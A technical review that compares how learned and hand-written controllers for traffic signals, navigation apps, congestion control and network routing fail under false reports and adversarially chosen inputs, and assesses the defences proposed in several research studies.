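Longer plans almost remove the problem when every vehicle is equipped, but make it much worse when fewer are. This is because a separate piece of hand-written code estimates where the unequipped vehicles are. It treats the farthest stopped car in a lane as the end of the queue and counts one car every 6.56 metres in front of it. One false report of a car stopped 200 metres back therefore adds about 30 imaginary cars.

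A five-stage plan can also postpone real vehicles to a later green, and the attacker can then delay them again in the next plan. In one of these simulations, cars waiting to turn left overflowed their lane and blocked traffic going straight. During the jam, 22% of vehicles on that approach needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute. The longer plans are not a remedy for now, because US officials expected it to take 25 to 30 years for 95% of vehicles to have the equipment.

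I-SIG strongly supports the view that bad reports are dangerous even without machine learning. It gives less support to the claim that the algorithm hardly matters, because one car sending false reports increased total delay by between 5% and 193%, depending on the software's planning method and its assumptions about vehicles it couldn't detect.

All of this was done in simulation. According to the team's web page, *Congestion Attack on CV-based Traffic Signal Control*, a road test would have needed hundreds of real vehicles, which was impossible for reasons of cost and ethics. When the team wrote the page, I-SIG was being installed in New York and Tampa.

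### Authentication and cross-checking

The obvious remedy is to make senders prove who they are. Under the US plan for connected vehicles, each vehicle would sign every message using digital certificates issued to it, and receivers would ignore any message without a valid signature. A scheme like this would have stopped the thousand ghost cars in Texas, since one person could not have obtained a thousand certificates.

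Certificates would not stop the attack on I-SIG. Chen, Yin and colleagues assumed that the certificates worked perfectly. Their attacker uses a real car, signs its reports with the car's valid certificate, and gives a false position.

So the remedy must also check the reports' contents against a source the attacker does not control. Many junctions already have vehicle detectors buried under the stop line, and Chen, Yin and colleagues suggest using them to check the radio messages. A detector there can show that the late car never arrived, but only after the other drivers have waited for it. Cameras covering the whole approach could detect the false report sooner, but would cost more. Statistical checks could also flag odd-looking vehicle data, though an attacker who controls the whole false journey can make it look normal.

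For Waze, Ben Sinai and colleagues favour checking a phone's reported position against the mobile phone mast it is connected to. An attacker would then need many SIM cards, and equipment to run them, near the targeted road. This would stop an attack run from a server in another country, but not one like Weckert's, which used 99 SIM cards in the street where he wanted the jam.

### Co-location edges

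Wang and colleagues propose a cheaper check that needs no help from phone companies. It relies on real phones, unlike scripts on a server, regularly coming near other real phones.

When two Waze users are close together, the Waze server sends one of their phones a random string of characters, which the phone briefly broadcasts as the name of a Wi-Fi network. The other phone picks up the name and sends it back to the server. Only a device within Wi-Fi range could receive the string, so the server records the meeting as a "co-location edge". In a test with real phones in cars on a highway at about 65 miles per hour, the exchange worked 98% of the time at distances under 80 metres and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

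Over weeks and months, the edges build up into a graph in which each point is a device and each edge joins two devices that have met, with more weight for pairs that meet often. Honest drivers form one large, well-connected region. An attacker can link the Sybil devices to one another at will, but can link them to the honest region only by taking a physical phone on the road to meet other drivers. A thousand Sybil devices may therefore be connected to the rest of the graph through only one phone.

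An existing algorithm, SybilRank, looks for this pattern. It starts from a few points known to be genuine, such as hotel Wi-Fi networks, and takes short random walks along the edges. A walk that starts among honest devices rarely crosses the few edges into the Sybil region. SybilRank calculates how likely the walks are to end at each device, adjusts for how many edges the device has, and treats devices with low scores as suspicious.

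No public data exist on which drivers meet each other, so the team tested detection on a simulated graph of 10,000 honest users and 1,000 Sybil devices. They scored detection by the chance that a randomly chosen Sybil device ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When all the Sybil devices depended on one physical phone, the score stayed above 0.98, even after that phone had made 50,000 links to honest users. The attacker needed about 500 physical phones to bring the score down to 0.5.

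Smaller groups were harder to find, with scores of 0.99 for a group of 100, 0.95 for 50 and 0.90 for 20. A score of 0.90 means that, on average, a tenth of honest users look more suspicious than a given Sybil device, which is 1,000 people if there are 10,000 honest users. Wang and colleagues still count this as success. The Technion team needed only 15 invented cars to create their jam, so even the groups hardest to find may be large enough to do harm.

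Waze could give less weight to suspicious devices instead of banning them. The researchers suggest doing this for new accounts, which have not yet had a chance to form edges. They recommended the scheme to Waze, but do not report that Waze adopted it. One drawback is that the scheme would give Waze a record of who had been near whom, even though tracking was one of the problems the study examined.

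### Where better checks would not help

Saleh and colleagues note in their study of the Cologne signal that attackers can steal credentials. A stolen key lets an attacker sign false messages as somebody else. The graph has a similar weakness. If someone hijacks ordinary drivers' phones, those phones already have years of genuine meetings behind them, so SybilRank would have no basis for flagging them.

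Weckert's cart is a more awkward case because its phones reported nothing false. Each was a real device with a real SIM card, moving down the street at the speed it reported. The only error was Google's assumption that 99 slow phones meant a line of slow cars. The phones would have passed a certificate check and a check against the nearest mast. They would probably have passed a check of co-location edges too, if they had spent some time around other people's phones. Wang and colleagues consider 100 physical phones a high cost for an attacker, but Weckert, an artist, used 99, all second-hand according to the Japan Media Arts Festival's *24th Art Division Social Impact Award*.

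Weckert got the idea from a May Day demonstration in Berlin, where Google Maps had shown the crowd as a traffic jam, according to Technology Decisions' *Little red wagon causes 'traffic jam' on Google Maps*. The demonstrators weren't trying to deceive anyone, so better verification would not have corrected the error, though a better rule for telling pedestrians from cars might have.

The view is least useful where a controller measures traffic itself. Blink uses no reports, and the retransmissions it counts really happen. Cross-checking would not protect Pytheas from someone who slows a video server's traffic either, because it would only confirm the viewers' complaints.

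## The view that learned controllers are no weaker than hand-written ones

Congestion controllers also measure the network themselves, so checking reports won't protect them. Their security then depends on how well their rules perform under hostile conditions. One might expect a neural network to perform worse than a rule that an engineer wrote and can explain.

The best evidence against that expectation comes from CCLab, in which Chen and colleagues attacked two learned controllers and five hand-written ones in emulation.

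### Orca, Canopy and their rivals

The two learned controllers are close relatives. Orca is a neural network sitting on top of Cubic. As Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis explain in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (2025), Cubic adjusts the congestion window every time an acknowledgement arrives, and the network makes coarser corrections at regular intervals. Its designers trained it with this reward:

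R = (T − λL) / B × D

T is throughput, L is the packet loss rate, λ sets how heavily losses count, and B is the maximum bandwidth. D equals 1 while the round-trip time stays within a set multiple of the lowest seen so far, and shrinks as the round-trip time grows beyond that. A controller therefore scores best when it fills the link without building up a queue.

Canopy uses the same reward but also trains with formal verification, which means proving that a program has some property across a whole range of inputs instead of testing individual examples. Its designers wanted a learned controller that would stay stable on unforeseen inputs.

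Among the hand-written controllers, Cubic responds to packet loss, while BBR sets its sending rate from estimates of the link's bandwidth and minimum round-trip time. Vegas slows down when delay suggests that a queue is forming, and Illinois responds to both loss and delay. TCP LP is for background transfers, such as software updates, that should give way to all other traffic.

### How CCLab attacks a controller

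CCLab runs real controller software over an artificial link, alongside an adversary trained by reinforcement learning. At each step the adversary observes the state of the network and makes one change. In one test it falsifies the minimum round-trip time, with a limit of either 5% or 50%. In the other it sets the link's bandwidth to between 1 and 96 megabits per second, without altering the measurements.

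With no further limit, the adversary learned to switch the bandwidth between its two extremes from one step to the next. No controller could do well on such a link, so the result was of little use for judging any of them. Chen and colleagues therefore capped the average change between steps, measured over a short window, at 48 megabits per second. That is still half the full range, so bandwidth on the adversary's links could still vary widely.

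Choosing the adversary's reward was harder. Negating the controller's own reward, R, left no sensible way to say which controller had suffered more, because R is a product and an adversary can shrink it by cutting throughput or by adding delay. In practice, the adversary mostly added delay to Orca and Canopy, while BBR and Vegas lost throughput and their delay fell. A connection that sends less usually has a shorter queue, so BBR and Vegas had partly moved to a more cautious balance between speed and delay.

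The reward they settled on is

R_adv = −U + P

where U is utilisation, the share of the available bandwidth that the connection uses. P is a fixed penalty that applies whenever the recent queuing delay, the time packets spend waiting in a buffer, is below the controller's normal average. The adversary gains by lowering utilisation, but pays the penalty if it does so merely by emptying the queue. All the losses can then be read on one scale.

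Chen and colleagues chose utilisation as the target because most TCP traffic is bulk transfers, for which speed matters more than a few milliseconds of delay.

### What the attacks cost each controller

When the false round-trip times were within 5% of the truth, only BBR lost more than a percentage point of utilisation. At 50%, the loss was about 3 points for Canopy, 8 for Orca, between 10 and 11 for Vegas, and 15 for BBR. Vegas's queuing delay fell slightly, so the constraint on delay did not hold perfectly, and a little of Vegas's loss may again come from sending less aggressively. On bandwidth recordings from real mobile networks, the losses were about 1 point for Canopy, 4 for Orca, 7 for BBR and 11 for Vegas.

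This test favours the learned controllers in one respect, because it falsifies a single signal and BBR calculates its speed directly from that signal. Random errors of up to 50% cut BBR's utilisation from 81% to 73%, which is over half the drop it suffered under attack, although its delay also fell. Cubic was not tested because it responds to packet loss and largely ignores round-trip times. It would presumably have lost almost no utilisation, which would have put a hand-written controller first.

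In the bandwidth test, Chen and colleagues trained one adversary against each of six controllers, including Cubic. They kept the most damaging trace (a record of bandwidth over time) from each adversary and ran all six controllers on all six traces. For comparison, they also ran the controllers on random traces with the same limits.

| Controller | Utilisation on random traces | Points lost on the trace built against it | Most points lost on any of the six traces |
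|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy (learned) | 90% | 7 | 7 |
| Orca (learned) | 96% | 10 | 12 |
| Vegas | 65% | 17 | 17 |
| Illinois | 99% | 15 | 18 |
| Cubic | 95% | 8 | 19 |
| TCP LP | 86% | 10 | 30 |

Judged by the last column, both learned controllers did better than every hand-written one.

Chen and colleagues found that, on the same trace, the congestion windows of Orca and Canopy changed about seven times as much per step as those of Illinois, the most variable of the hand-written controllers, and around forty times as much as Cubic's. This counts against one possible explanation, that a neural network makes smoother adjustments than a rule with fixed thresholds. They suggest instead that the learned controllers make large changes at the right moments. In the runs they plotted, Orca's window rose and fell with the available bandwidth, while Cubic's followed it only loosely. This explanation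 is plausible, but it rests on a few example plots and not on a measurement of how quickly each controller reacts.

TCP LP's large loss has a clearer cause. In the trace built against it, the bandwidth repeatedly rises and falls. TCP LP doesn't slow down enough during each fall, so the leftover queue grows a little every time. After several cycles the delay crosses a threshold and TCP LP cuts its window sharply, often just as bandwidth is becoming available again. It then rebuilds the window slowly, and the next build-up of delay triggers another cut before the window has recovered. Orca used 93% of the link on the same trace, but TCP LP is designed to back off at the first sign of congestion, which explains part of its 30-point loss.

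### Hidden faults in hand-written controllers

The weaknesses that people find when they search hand-written controllers for them also support this view. Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019), in *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples*, proposed training a reinforcement-learning program to find conditions in which a protocol does badly even though it could do well. Their workshop paper covered video streaming and congestion control.

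*AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, extended the idea from simulated protocols to code that computers actually run, testing the 17 congestion controllers in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It replaced reinforcement learning with a genetic algorithm, which starts from a population of random network traces, keeps those that do the most damage, and combines and alters them to make the next generation. Each trace sets the bandwidth, delay and buffer size. Because noise in the emulation can make a trace score well by luck, the program spends the last tenth of its time re-running the best candidates.

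A trace's score is the gap in performance between the target and another controller under the same conditions. If Cubic gets 50 megabits per second and BBR gets 10, the score against BBR is 0.8. The program ran 544 tests, pairing each of the 17 controllers with each of the other 16, once for throughput alone and once for throughput and delay together. It found damaging conditions in 448 of them.

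That number is less serious than it sounds, because controllers strike different balances between speed and delay. It would be odd if any of them beat all the others everywhere, and a small gap between two of them is not a flaw. The largest gaps matter more. When only throughput was counted, the search could push Vegas below a tenth of what any other controller achieved, and BBR below a fifth.

BBR's result came from a kernel fault. The delay on the link stayed high for about a second and then dropped suddenly, so later packets overtook earlier ones. The sender treated the late packets as lost and resent one. When both copies arrived, the receiver did not update its count of received data and kept requesting data it already had. The sender eventually stopped and waited for a timeout. Ahmed and colleagues did not find this fault in a newer kernel.

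They also found conditions in which a connection ran normally for 40 to 80 seconds, then waited for each packet to be acknowledged before sending the next for the rest of the test. BBR's developers acknowledged the problem.

New versions don't reliably remove old weaknesses either. In some conditions, the first version of BBR got more than five times the throughput of the third. In another case, Cubic got 12 times as much bandwidth as BBR's first version when they shared a link, but about a twelfth as much as the third version when it shared a link with that one. All four of the kernel's controllers for using two links at once could do worse with two links than with one, and in one case throughput fell by 85.5%.

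Decades of use have not made hand-written controllers safe from an adversary who can choose the network conditions. But *AdvNet* includes no learned controllers, so it can't show whether they would have done any better.

Evidence from roads is less direct. One false car badly misled I-SIG, a hand-written controller, while the learned controller in the Cologne simulation still beat a fixed timetable under the restricted roadside attack. But false reports don't affect a fixed timetable, and the learned controller did worse than the timetable once an attacker could alter any of the controller's inputs.

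### Weaknesses in the comparison

CCLab's ranking depends heavily on which column of the table one reads. Cubic lost 8 points on the traces built against Cubic, and Orca lost 10 on those built against Orca. Cubic falls behind because of traces built against other controllers. It lost about 19 points on those for Vegas, 18 on those for Canopy and 13 on those for Illinois, each more than Orca lost on any trace.

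Orca, Cubic, Illinois and TCP LP all did worst on a trace built against some other controller. As Chen and colleagues say, this shows that hostile conditions carry over from one controller to another, but it also means that the adversaries were not finding the worst cases. TCP LP lost 10 points on the trace built against it and 30 on one built against another controller. Chen and colleagues suggest that traces built against other controllers reduce utilisation more because they cause less queuing. That can't explain TCP LP's result, because its queuing delay was just over 10 milliseconds on both traces. If the search missed two thirds of TCP LP's weakness, it may have missed much of Orca's or Canopy's too, so every figure in the table is best read as a minimum.

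Orca's queuing delay, which the utilisation score doesn't count, also rose under its own adversary, from about 13 to 62 milliseconds. A user might notice that on a video call, though perhaps not while downloading a file. Cubic also had a long queue on the same trace, at 51 milliseconds, but it used 95% of the link against Orca's 85%. So Orca was worse on both measures in conditions where its underlying controller, Cubic, did fine. Orca was slightly behind Cubic on the trace built against Cubic, although it was ahead on the other four.

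Results from two controllers are weak evidence for a claim about learned controllers in general, especially when the two share a reward and one was designed for robustness. The tests may also have favored the learned controllers, because the bandwidth range came from the data that Canopy's designers had used, and Chen and colleagues describe it as typical of conditions in the training data.

They also do not claim to model an attacker. In the bandwidth test, they treat the changes as ones that might occur naturally, through competing traffic or a change of route. An attacker could produce a similar effect by flooding a shared link in a planned pattern. But to squeeze a connection from 96 megabits per second down to 1, the attacker would need to send about 95 megabits per second, and could then simply keep the link full.

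### Studies with the opposite result

Mazilu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, also in emulation. They compared Orca and two other learned controllers, Sage and Astraea, with Cubic and BBRv3. Every ten seconds they picked a new bandwidth between 1 and 100 megabits per second and a new round-trip time between 20 and 200 milliseconds. Cubic made the best use of the changing link, with BBRv3 close behind. Astraea got less than half the available bandwidth, and Sage did worst.

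Much of the trouble has been traced to how the learned controllers use the minimum round-trip time. They use the lowest value recorded so far as the delay of an empty path. If the path then becomes longer, they treat the extra delay as congestion and slow down, even though there is no queue. Sage, Orca and Astraea were all trained on links with varying bandwidth but a fixed base delay.

This seems to conflict with CCLab, where the learned controllers coped well with a false minimum. The difference is probably due to the size of the error. CCLab kept the false value within 50% of the true one, but if a path's delay rises from 20 to 200 milliseconds, the remembered minimum is 90% too low.

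CCLab also kept the link's delay fixed in its bandwidth test. Chen and colleagues expect delay to matter less than bandwidth and leave it for later work. *AdvNet*, which shares authors with CCLab, treats changes in delay as critical for finding bad conditions. Lengthening the delay is one of the easier changes for an attacker on the path to make, since it only requires holding packets back.

Chen and colleagues make the fair objection that comparisons like this one use conditions fixed in advance and don't look for each controller's worst case. The ranking can also change with the type of disturbance. When Mazilu and colleagues kept the delay constant and dropped up to 5% of packets at random, the learned controllers held up while Cubic and BBR slowed badly.

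The same study also measured the effect on other connections, which CCLab did not. With a small buffer, an Orca connection took almost the whole link from the Cubic connections sharing it, and in some tests got close to 100 times their throughput. BBR also crowded out Cubic, so the problem is not limited to learned controllers. But it matters for gaming, because a sender who wants more than a fair share can install a more aggressive controller without having to deceive anyone.

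Much of the danger seems to come from conditions a controller did not train on. Astraea shared bandwidth very fairly within its training range and much less fairly beyond it. *CCA Reimagined* (2026) also notes that controllers trained in simulation often do poorly on unfamiliar networks. This is a bigger problem for security than for everyday use, since an attacker can choose the unfamiliar conditions.

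### Searching for Sage's worst case

In *Computers Can Learn from the Heuristic Designs and Master Internet Congestion Control*, Yen, Abbasloo and Chao (2023) took the unusual approach of training a controller, Sage, entirely on recordings of hand-written controllers running on many emulated networks. They did this because no hand-written controller is best everywhere. Vegas was at or near the top in 39% of their tests with a single connection, but in under 1% of those where it shared the network with Cubic. Cubic's figures were 17% and 67%.

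Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, searched for the conditions that hurt Sage most. They measured regret:

regret(e) = J(best hand-written controller in e) − J(Sage in e)

Here e is a sequence of network conditions, and J is a score that combines throughput, delay and loss. The best hand-written controller is whichever of BBR, Cubic and NewReno, an older loss-based design, scores highest in e. If conditions are too poor for any controller to do well, they all score badly and the regret is small. A large regret means that Sage failed where a good result was possible. CCLab's main figures don't distinguish these cases, because they compare results on a hostile trace with results on random traces, not with another controller's results on the same trace.

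In emulation, Sage fell 63.8% short of the best hand-written controller on the conditions the search found, compared with 1.7% on ordinary ones. Even random changes to the network produced a gap of about 40%, so an attacker might not need a clever search. On one fast link with occasional packet loss, Sage's throughput was 94% below BBR's because Sage slowed down far too much after each loss.

That last result is the opposite of what Mazilu and colleagues found, which was that Sage withstood random loss and BBR did not. The amount of loss may explain the difference. The average loss rate in their tests was above the 2% at which the third version of BBR starts to slow down, and a few scattered losses might not affect BBR.

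Sage's 63.8% doesn't show that learned controllers are weaker, because the search targeted only Sage's failures. Any single controller will look poor against the best of three others, chosen separately for each set of conditions. *AdvNet*'s search found gaps of more than 80% for BBR and more than 90% for Vegas when comparing each with only one rival at a time. Those gaps measure only throughput, and the kernel fault caused much of BBR's, so they aren't directly comparable with Sage's figure. But they strongly suggest that the search used on Sage would have found failures in BBR and Vegas too.

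Such rankings depend heavily on the test. For example, TCP LP was the easiest controller to harm in CCLab but among the hardest in *AdvNet* when only throughput counted.

A learned system can also fail in ways that a simple rule would avoid. In simulation, Hè and colleagues ran their search on Park, a learned program that assigns incoming jobs to fast and slow servers. Under the conditions they found, Park sent 76% of all jobs to one slow server, up from 6% normally, although at least one fast server was idle 98% of the time. A one-line rule that sends each job to the server that will finish it soonest avoids this failure.

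The two kinds of controller may differ most in how they can be repaired. Ahmed and colleagues traced BBR's stall to an error in how the kernel counted packets, which a programmer can correct without changing anything else. Sage has no equivalent line of code to fix, and when Hè and colleagues trained it further on the conditions where it failed, it recovered only part of the lost throughput and got worse on ordinary networks, because the same weights determine its behavior in both settings.

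## How badly a system fitted to past demand can fail on chosen inputs

Failure is easier to measure in traffic engineering than in congestion control. Once an interval is over, the operator knows how much traffic each origin sent to each destination. Researchers can then compute the best way to have split that traffic and compare a controller with this ideal, not only with other controllers.

Several teams have made this comparison for DOTE, a learned controller that Perry, Frujeri and colleagues introduced in *A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing* (2023). Operators normally forecast the next demand matrix and then solve an optimisation problem for that forecast. Engineers usually judge a forecast by its average squared error, which gives errors for every pair of cities equal weight, even though errors matter far more where links are nearly full. DOTE instead uses a neural network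 to compute the path splits for the next interval, typically a few minutes, directly from the last twelve demand matrices.

DOTE's usual goal is a low maximum link utilisation, the load on the busiest link relative to its capacity:

L(R, D) = max over all links e of f_e / c_e

R is the set of path splits, D is the demand matrix that actually arrives, f_e is the traffic that R and D put on link e, and c_e is the link's capacity. A value above 1 means that some link has more traffic than it can carry. To separate bad splits from heavy demand, researchers divide by the best value that any splits could have achieved:

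ratio to the optimum = L(R, D) / min over R′ of L(R′, D)

In simulations with recorded traffic from three real networks, DOTE's ratio was usually close to 1, which is perfect. Perry and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training reaches the lowest possible expected utilisation. The proof assumes that live demand follows the same probability distribution as the training data, but an attacker's traffic doesn't have to.

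### A network with three links

Suppose links X, S and Y each have a capacity of 10. Demand A can use X or S, and demand B can use Y or S. In the records, A is always 15 and B is always 5. The best plan is to send 7.5 of A over X, 7.5 of A over S, and all of B over Y. Maximum link utilisation is then 0.75.

If the demands swap, so that A is 5 and B is 15, but the splits stay the same, X and S carry 2.5 each and Y receives 15, which puts Y's utilisation at 1.5. The best splits would put A on X and divide B between Y and S, for a utilisation of 0.75 again. The ratio to the optimum is 2, even though total traffic hasn't changed and the network as a whole has a third of its capacity free.

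The system was right to use S for A, because B had never needed S. An engineer who set fixed splits by hand from the same records would have made the same choice and failed in the same way.

The swap would appear in DOTE's next input, and DOTE could then change the splits. The new splits might not be good, since its training data included nothing like this swap, and an attacker could swap the demands back as soon as the splits changed.

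### Random noise and chosen changes

Perry and colleagues tested DOTE's response to unexpected demand by multiplying each demand by its own random factor. With factors between 0.65 and 1.35, maximum link utilisation on GEANT, a European research network, was 3.8% above the optimum on average. The gap was 13% at the 90th percentile and up to 28% at the 99th. GEANT's records contain one set of demands every 15 minutes, so a one-in-a-hundred interval would come about once a day. On two other networks, with synthetic traffic, the gap was only 1.4% at the 99th percentile.

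Independent noise is a weak test because much of it cancels out. Suppose a link carries 50 equal demands, each multiplied by a random factor with a standard deviation of about 20%. The total load then has a standard deviation of only 20%/√50, or about 3%. An attacker who could choose the factors would raise all 50 demands together and add 35% to the load.

Even chosen changes of this size have a limited effect if the splits stay fixed. Suppose the splits were ideal for the expected demand, and no single demand then moves by more than a fraction α. The load on the busiest link can grow by a factor of at most 1 + α, and the optimum can shrink to no less than 1 − α of its old value. So the ratio is at most

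(1 + α) / (1 − α)

which is about 2.1 when α is 0.35. For a ratio of 6, at least one demand would have to move by 71% or more.

*End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems* (Namyar, Schapira and colleagues, 2024) reported that a state-of-the-art learned pipeline for traffic engineering could do six times worse than the optimum, much worse than its designers had found. If the pipeline's traffic splits were near-ideal to begin with, the search for bad inputs must have either changed some demands by far more than the noise in DOTE's test or changed the history that the model takes as input.

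The search is gray-box, so it can use gradients, which measure how much the result changes for a small change in each input. A white-box search would need an exact mathematical description of the neural network, which is impractical, and a black-box search is slow when there are hundreds of demands to vary.

DOTE is easy to attack with a gradient-based search because it is trained with gradients. Every step from the recorded demands to the load on the busiest link is differentiable. A search can start from an ordinary demand matrix, calculate which demands to raise and which to lower to widen the gap from the optimum, change them slightly, and repeat until the gap stops growing. If another part of the pipeline has no usable gradient, the search can estimate one by changing that part's inputs slightly and rerunning it.

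Gradients help in finding inputs that make a system perform badly, but the search can work without them. *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* reports a test of LENS on LMTE, a system that uses a large language model to split traffic. LENS uses reinforcement learning to train a second program to edit the demand matrix step by step, rewarding it for the difference between what the best splits could deliver and what LMTE delivers. LENS then freezes the demands that contribute most to this gap and keeps adjusting the rest.

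LMTE scored above 99.5% on its test data. With no limits on demand, LENS found a demand matrix on which LMTE delivered less traffic than the best splits would have, a shortfall equal to 57.5% of the network's total link capacity. The shortfall fell to 15.4% of capacity when no single demand could exceed the largest in the training data and total demand could not exceed the largest total there.

The second figure is more relevant to an attack, although the limits are still loose because they let a quiet pair of cities suddenly exchange as much traffic as the busiest pair ever had. The 99.5% was also easy to achieve, because LMTE's data came from a gravity model, which sets the traffic between two places according to their sizes. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *FIGRET* that traffic made this way follows the general trend of real traffic but has none of its bursts.

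A weak search can make a system look safe. Under the same limits, the best of the simpler black-box methods found a gap only about a third as large as the one LENS found.

### Bursts where nobody expects them

FIGRET is an attempt to prepare a system like DOTE for bursts. It starts from a quantity called path sensitivity, which is the share of a pair's traffic on a path divided by the capacity of that path's narrowest link. If sensitivity is high, a sudden burst will land mostly on one path with little room for it. FIGRET adds a penalty to the training objective:

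loss = L(R, D) + sum over all pairs of (variance of past demand × highest path sensitivity)

FIGRET spreads traffic over several paths for source-destination pairs whose past traffic was bursty, and keeps steady pairs on their best path. In simulations of two networks with bursty traffic, it had 41% and 53.9% fewer serious congestion events than DOTE, respectively, and its average maximum link utilisation was about 5% lower.

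Past variance may be a poor guide to what an attacker will do, and Liu and colleagues' own example of the design shows this weakness. Links with a capacity of 2 join three places, A, B and C, in a triangle. Normally, one unit of traffic goes from A to B, one from A to C and one from B to C. In a burst, one of these demands rises to 4. The table gives the maximum link utilisation for three ways of splitting the traffic.

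| Splits | No burst | Burst from B to C | Burst from A to B, or A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything takes the direct link | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Every demand is divided evenly over two paths | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Only B to C is divided | 0.69 | 1.25 | 2.19 |

The last row shows the plan tailored to a network where only the traffic from B to C has burst before. The best possible value under any of the bursts is 1.25, which this plan achieves when traffic from B to C bursts. For a burst anywhere else, it is 1.75 times worse than the optimum and slightly worse than no protection. Liu and colleagues reasonably argue that a demand that never bursts needs no protection, but an attacker who knew which demands had been quiet could make one of them burst.

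Devraj, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2025), in *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering*, tested DOTE on real demand that was unlike its training data. They trained it on 300 consecutive demand matrices from a large provider's network, added realistic measurement errors, and compared it in simulation with their own system, SYMPHONY. The two systems kept maximum link utilisation about equally low on 100 later matrices picked at random, but DOTE did worse on later matrices picked for being furthest from the training data.

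This test falls between random noise and an attack, because the team chose the hardest matrices but ordinary users had produced them. It also put DOTE at a slight disadvantage, because DOTE trained on only 300 matrices here, compared with months of data in the original study.

SYMPHONY solves an optimisation problem for the latest forecast and has no training data to go out of date. It adds a small penalty on the square of each link's utilisation, which favours spreading traffic out and guarantees that a small change in forecast demand can change the traffic allocation only by a limited amount. A forecast that was far from actual demand would still produce a poor allocation.

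### Hand-written methods have bad cases too

Exact optimisation can be slow on a large network, so operators often use hand-written shortcuts. Microsoft uses one called demand pinning, which sends any demand at or below a threshold over its shortest path. An optimiser then places the larger demands in the remaining capacity.

Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization*, give a small example of demand pinning performing badly. The links from place 1 to place 2 and from place 2 to place 3 each have a capacity of 100, and a detour from 1 to 3 has a capacity of 50. The demands are 100 from 1 to 2, 100 from 2 to 3, and 50 from 1 to 3. With a threshold of 50, demand pinning sends the last demand through place 2, where it takes half the capacity of each link. The network then delivers 150 units, although it could have delivered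 all 250 by using the detour.

The program MetaOpt finds such cases automatically. It treats the demands as unknowns and uses a solver to find the values that maximise the difference in performance between the best method and the shortcut, demand pinning. Both methods are optimisation problems themselves, so MetaOpt first rewrites the search as a single problem that standard solvers can handle. This white-box search works because demand pinning is simple enough to write down exactly.

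On a network of nearly 200 nodes, demand pinning fell short of the optimum by 33.9% of total link capacity. A second shortcut, POP, divides the demands at random into groups, gives each group an equal share of every link and solves the groups separately. It fell short by 20%. The search may have missed worse cases, so the largest possible shortfalls could be larger than these figures.

The gaps shrank by less than 1% when the team required realistic demands, with only a few pairs of places exchanging traffic. LMTE's gap shrank by almost three quarters under the limits set in its own study. Because the two studies used different networks and limits, they can't show whether learned systems do better or worse than shortcuts, but they do show that both have bad cases. In congestion control, Chen and colleagues found that learned controllers lost less than hand-written ones when an adversary chose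 the bandwidth.

Demand pinning was easier to repair than Sage, the learned congestion controller that retraining only partly fixed. The bad cases involved small demands travelling long distances, so the team stopped pinning any demand whose shortest path had too many hops. This reduced the gap by a factor of 12.5.

For now, the shortcuts may also matter more in practice. Devraj and colleagues wrote in 2025 that deep learning had yet to reach production in traffic engineering.

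### Misleading the forecast

The damage described so far comes from demand that arrives after the system has fixed its splits. An attacker can also send traffic while the system is collecting its recent history and then stop.

Many operators forecast each demand from its own recent values. On real traffic, Perry and colleagues found that simple linear regression was among the most accurate methods:

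forecast = w_1 D_{t−1} + w_2 D_{t−2} + … + w_12 D_{t−12}

The D terms are one pair's last twelve demands, and the w terms are fitted weights. The weights must add up to about 1 for the formula to forecast steady traffic correctly. An attacker who adds 10 units to a pair's demand in each of twelve consecutive intervals therefore raises that pair's forecast by about 10 units.

In the three-link network, suppose honest demand is 5 for A and 15 for B, and the attacker adds 10 to A. The system now predicts 15 for each. It sends two thirds of A over X, two thirds of B over Y, and the rest of both over S, which fills every link exactly. When the attacker stops, Y still carries 10 units of B, a utilisation of 1. The best splits would reduce the maximum utilisation to 0.75, so the ratio of actual to best is 1.33, with none of the attacker's traffic on the network at the time. The effect could last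 longer if the operator later retrains on data from the attack.

Small forecasting errors can cause trouble even without an attacker. Some cloud providers have divided their networks into slices, each with its own controller, so that one faulty controller can't bring down the whole network. Each controller measures demand separately. Devraj and colleagues found that two controllers' figures for the same moment differed by more than 10% for a quarter of all pairs. The bandwidth the controllers assigned to the same path sometimes differed by almost 80%.

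The errors grow because the optimisation problem is a linear program, whose best solution generally lies at a corner of the set of possible solutions. A slight change in demand can make a distant corner the best one. One controller may then send 100 gigabits per second along a path where another's plan allows for only 50. Devraj and colleagues found that such mismatches could overload links by more than 30%. An attacker might widen them by timing bursts to fall between the controllers' measurements, but would need to know precisely when each controller measures.

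Road and mobile services also use recent data to estimate current conditions. Attackers exploited this with invented cars on Waze and with ten false reports in the 5G study. They needed few reports because the forecast covered a single road or phone. Each entry in a large network's demand matrix adds up the traffic of many users, so any one user has much less influence.

### How much traffic an attacker would need

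If the worst demand matrices hardly ever occur in ordinary traffic, operators have little reason to worry about meeting one by accident. DOTE's average gap of 3.8% under random noise is a fair guide to what users would experience without an attacker. Rarity offers less protection against someone who can choose the demand, because a pattern that is rare in ordinary traffic may still be easy to produce on purpose.

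The three-link network gives a rough idea of how much traffic an attacker would have to add or move. Honest traffic starts at 15 for A and 5 for B. One kind of attacker can only add new traffic to B. Another already accounts for some of A's traffic, perhaps as a large customer, and can move it to B.

| Attacker's action | Utilisation of Y | Best possible maximum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 units to B | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
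| Adds 10 units to B | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| Adds 25 units to B | 3.00 | 1.50 | 2.0 |
| Moves 5 units from A to B | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Moves 10 units from A to B | 1.50 | 0.75 | 2.0 |

Filling Y takes 5 units, a quarter of the network's normal traffic, whether the attacker adds traffic or moves existing traffic. Reaching a ratio of 2 by adding traffic takes 25 units, which is more than all the honest users send, and by then even the best splits would overload the links. Moving existing traffic takes only about 8.3 units, slightly less than a full reversal of demand requires. Most outsiders therefore could not fully reverse demand, but a large customer might manage part of the reversal.

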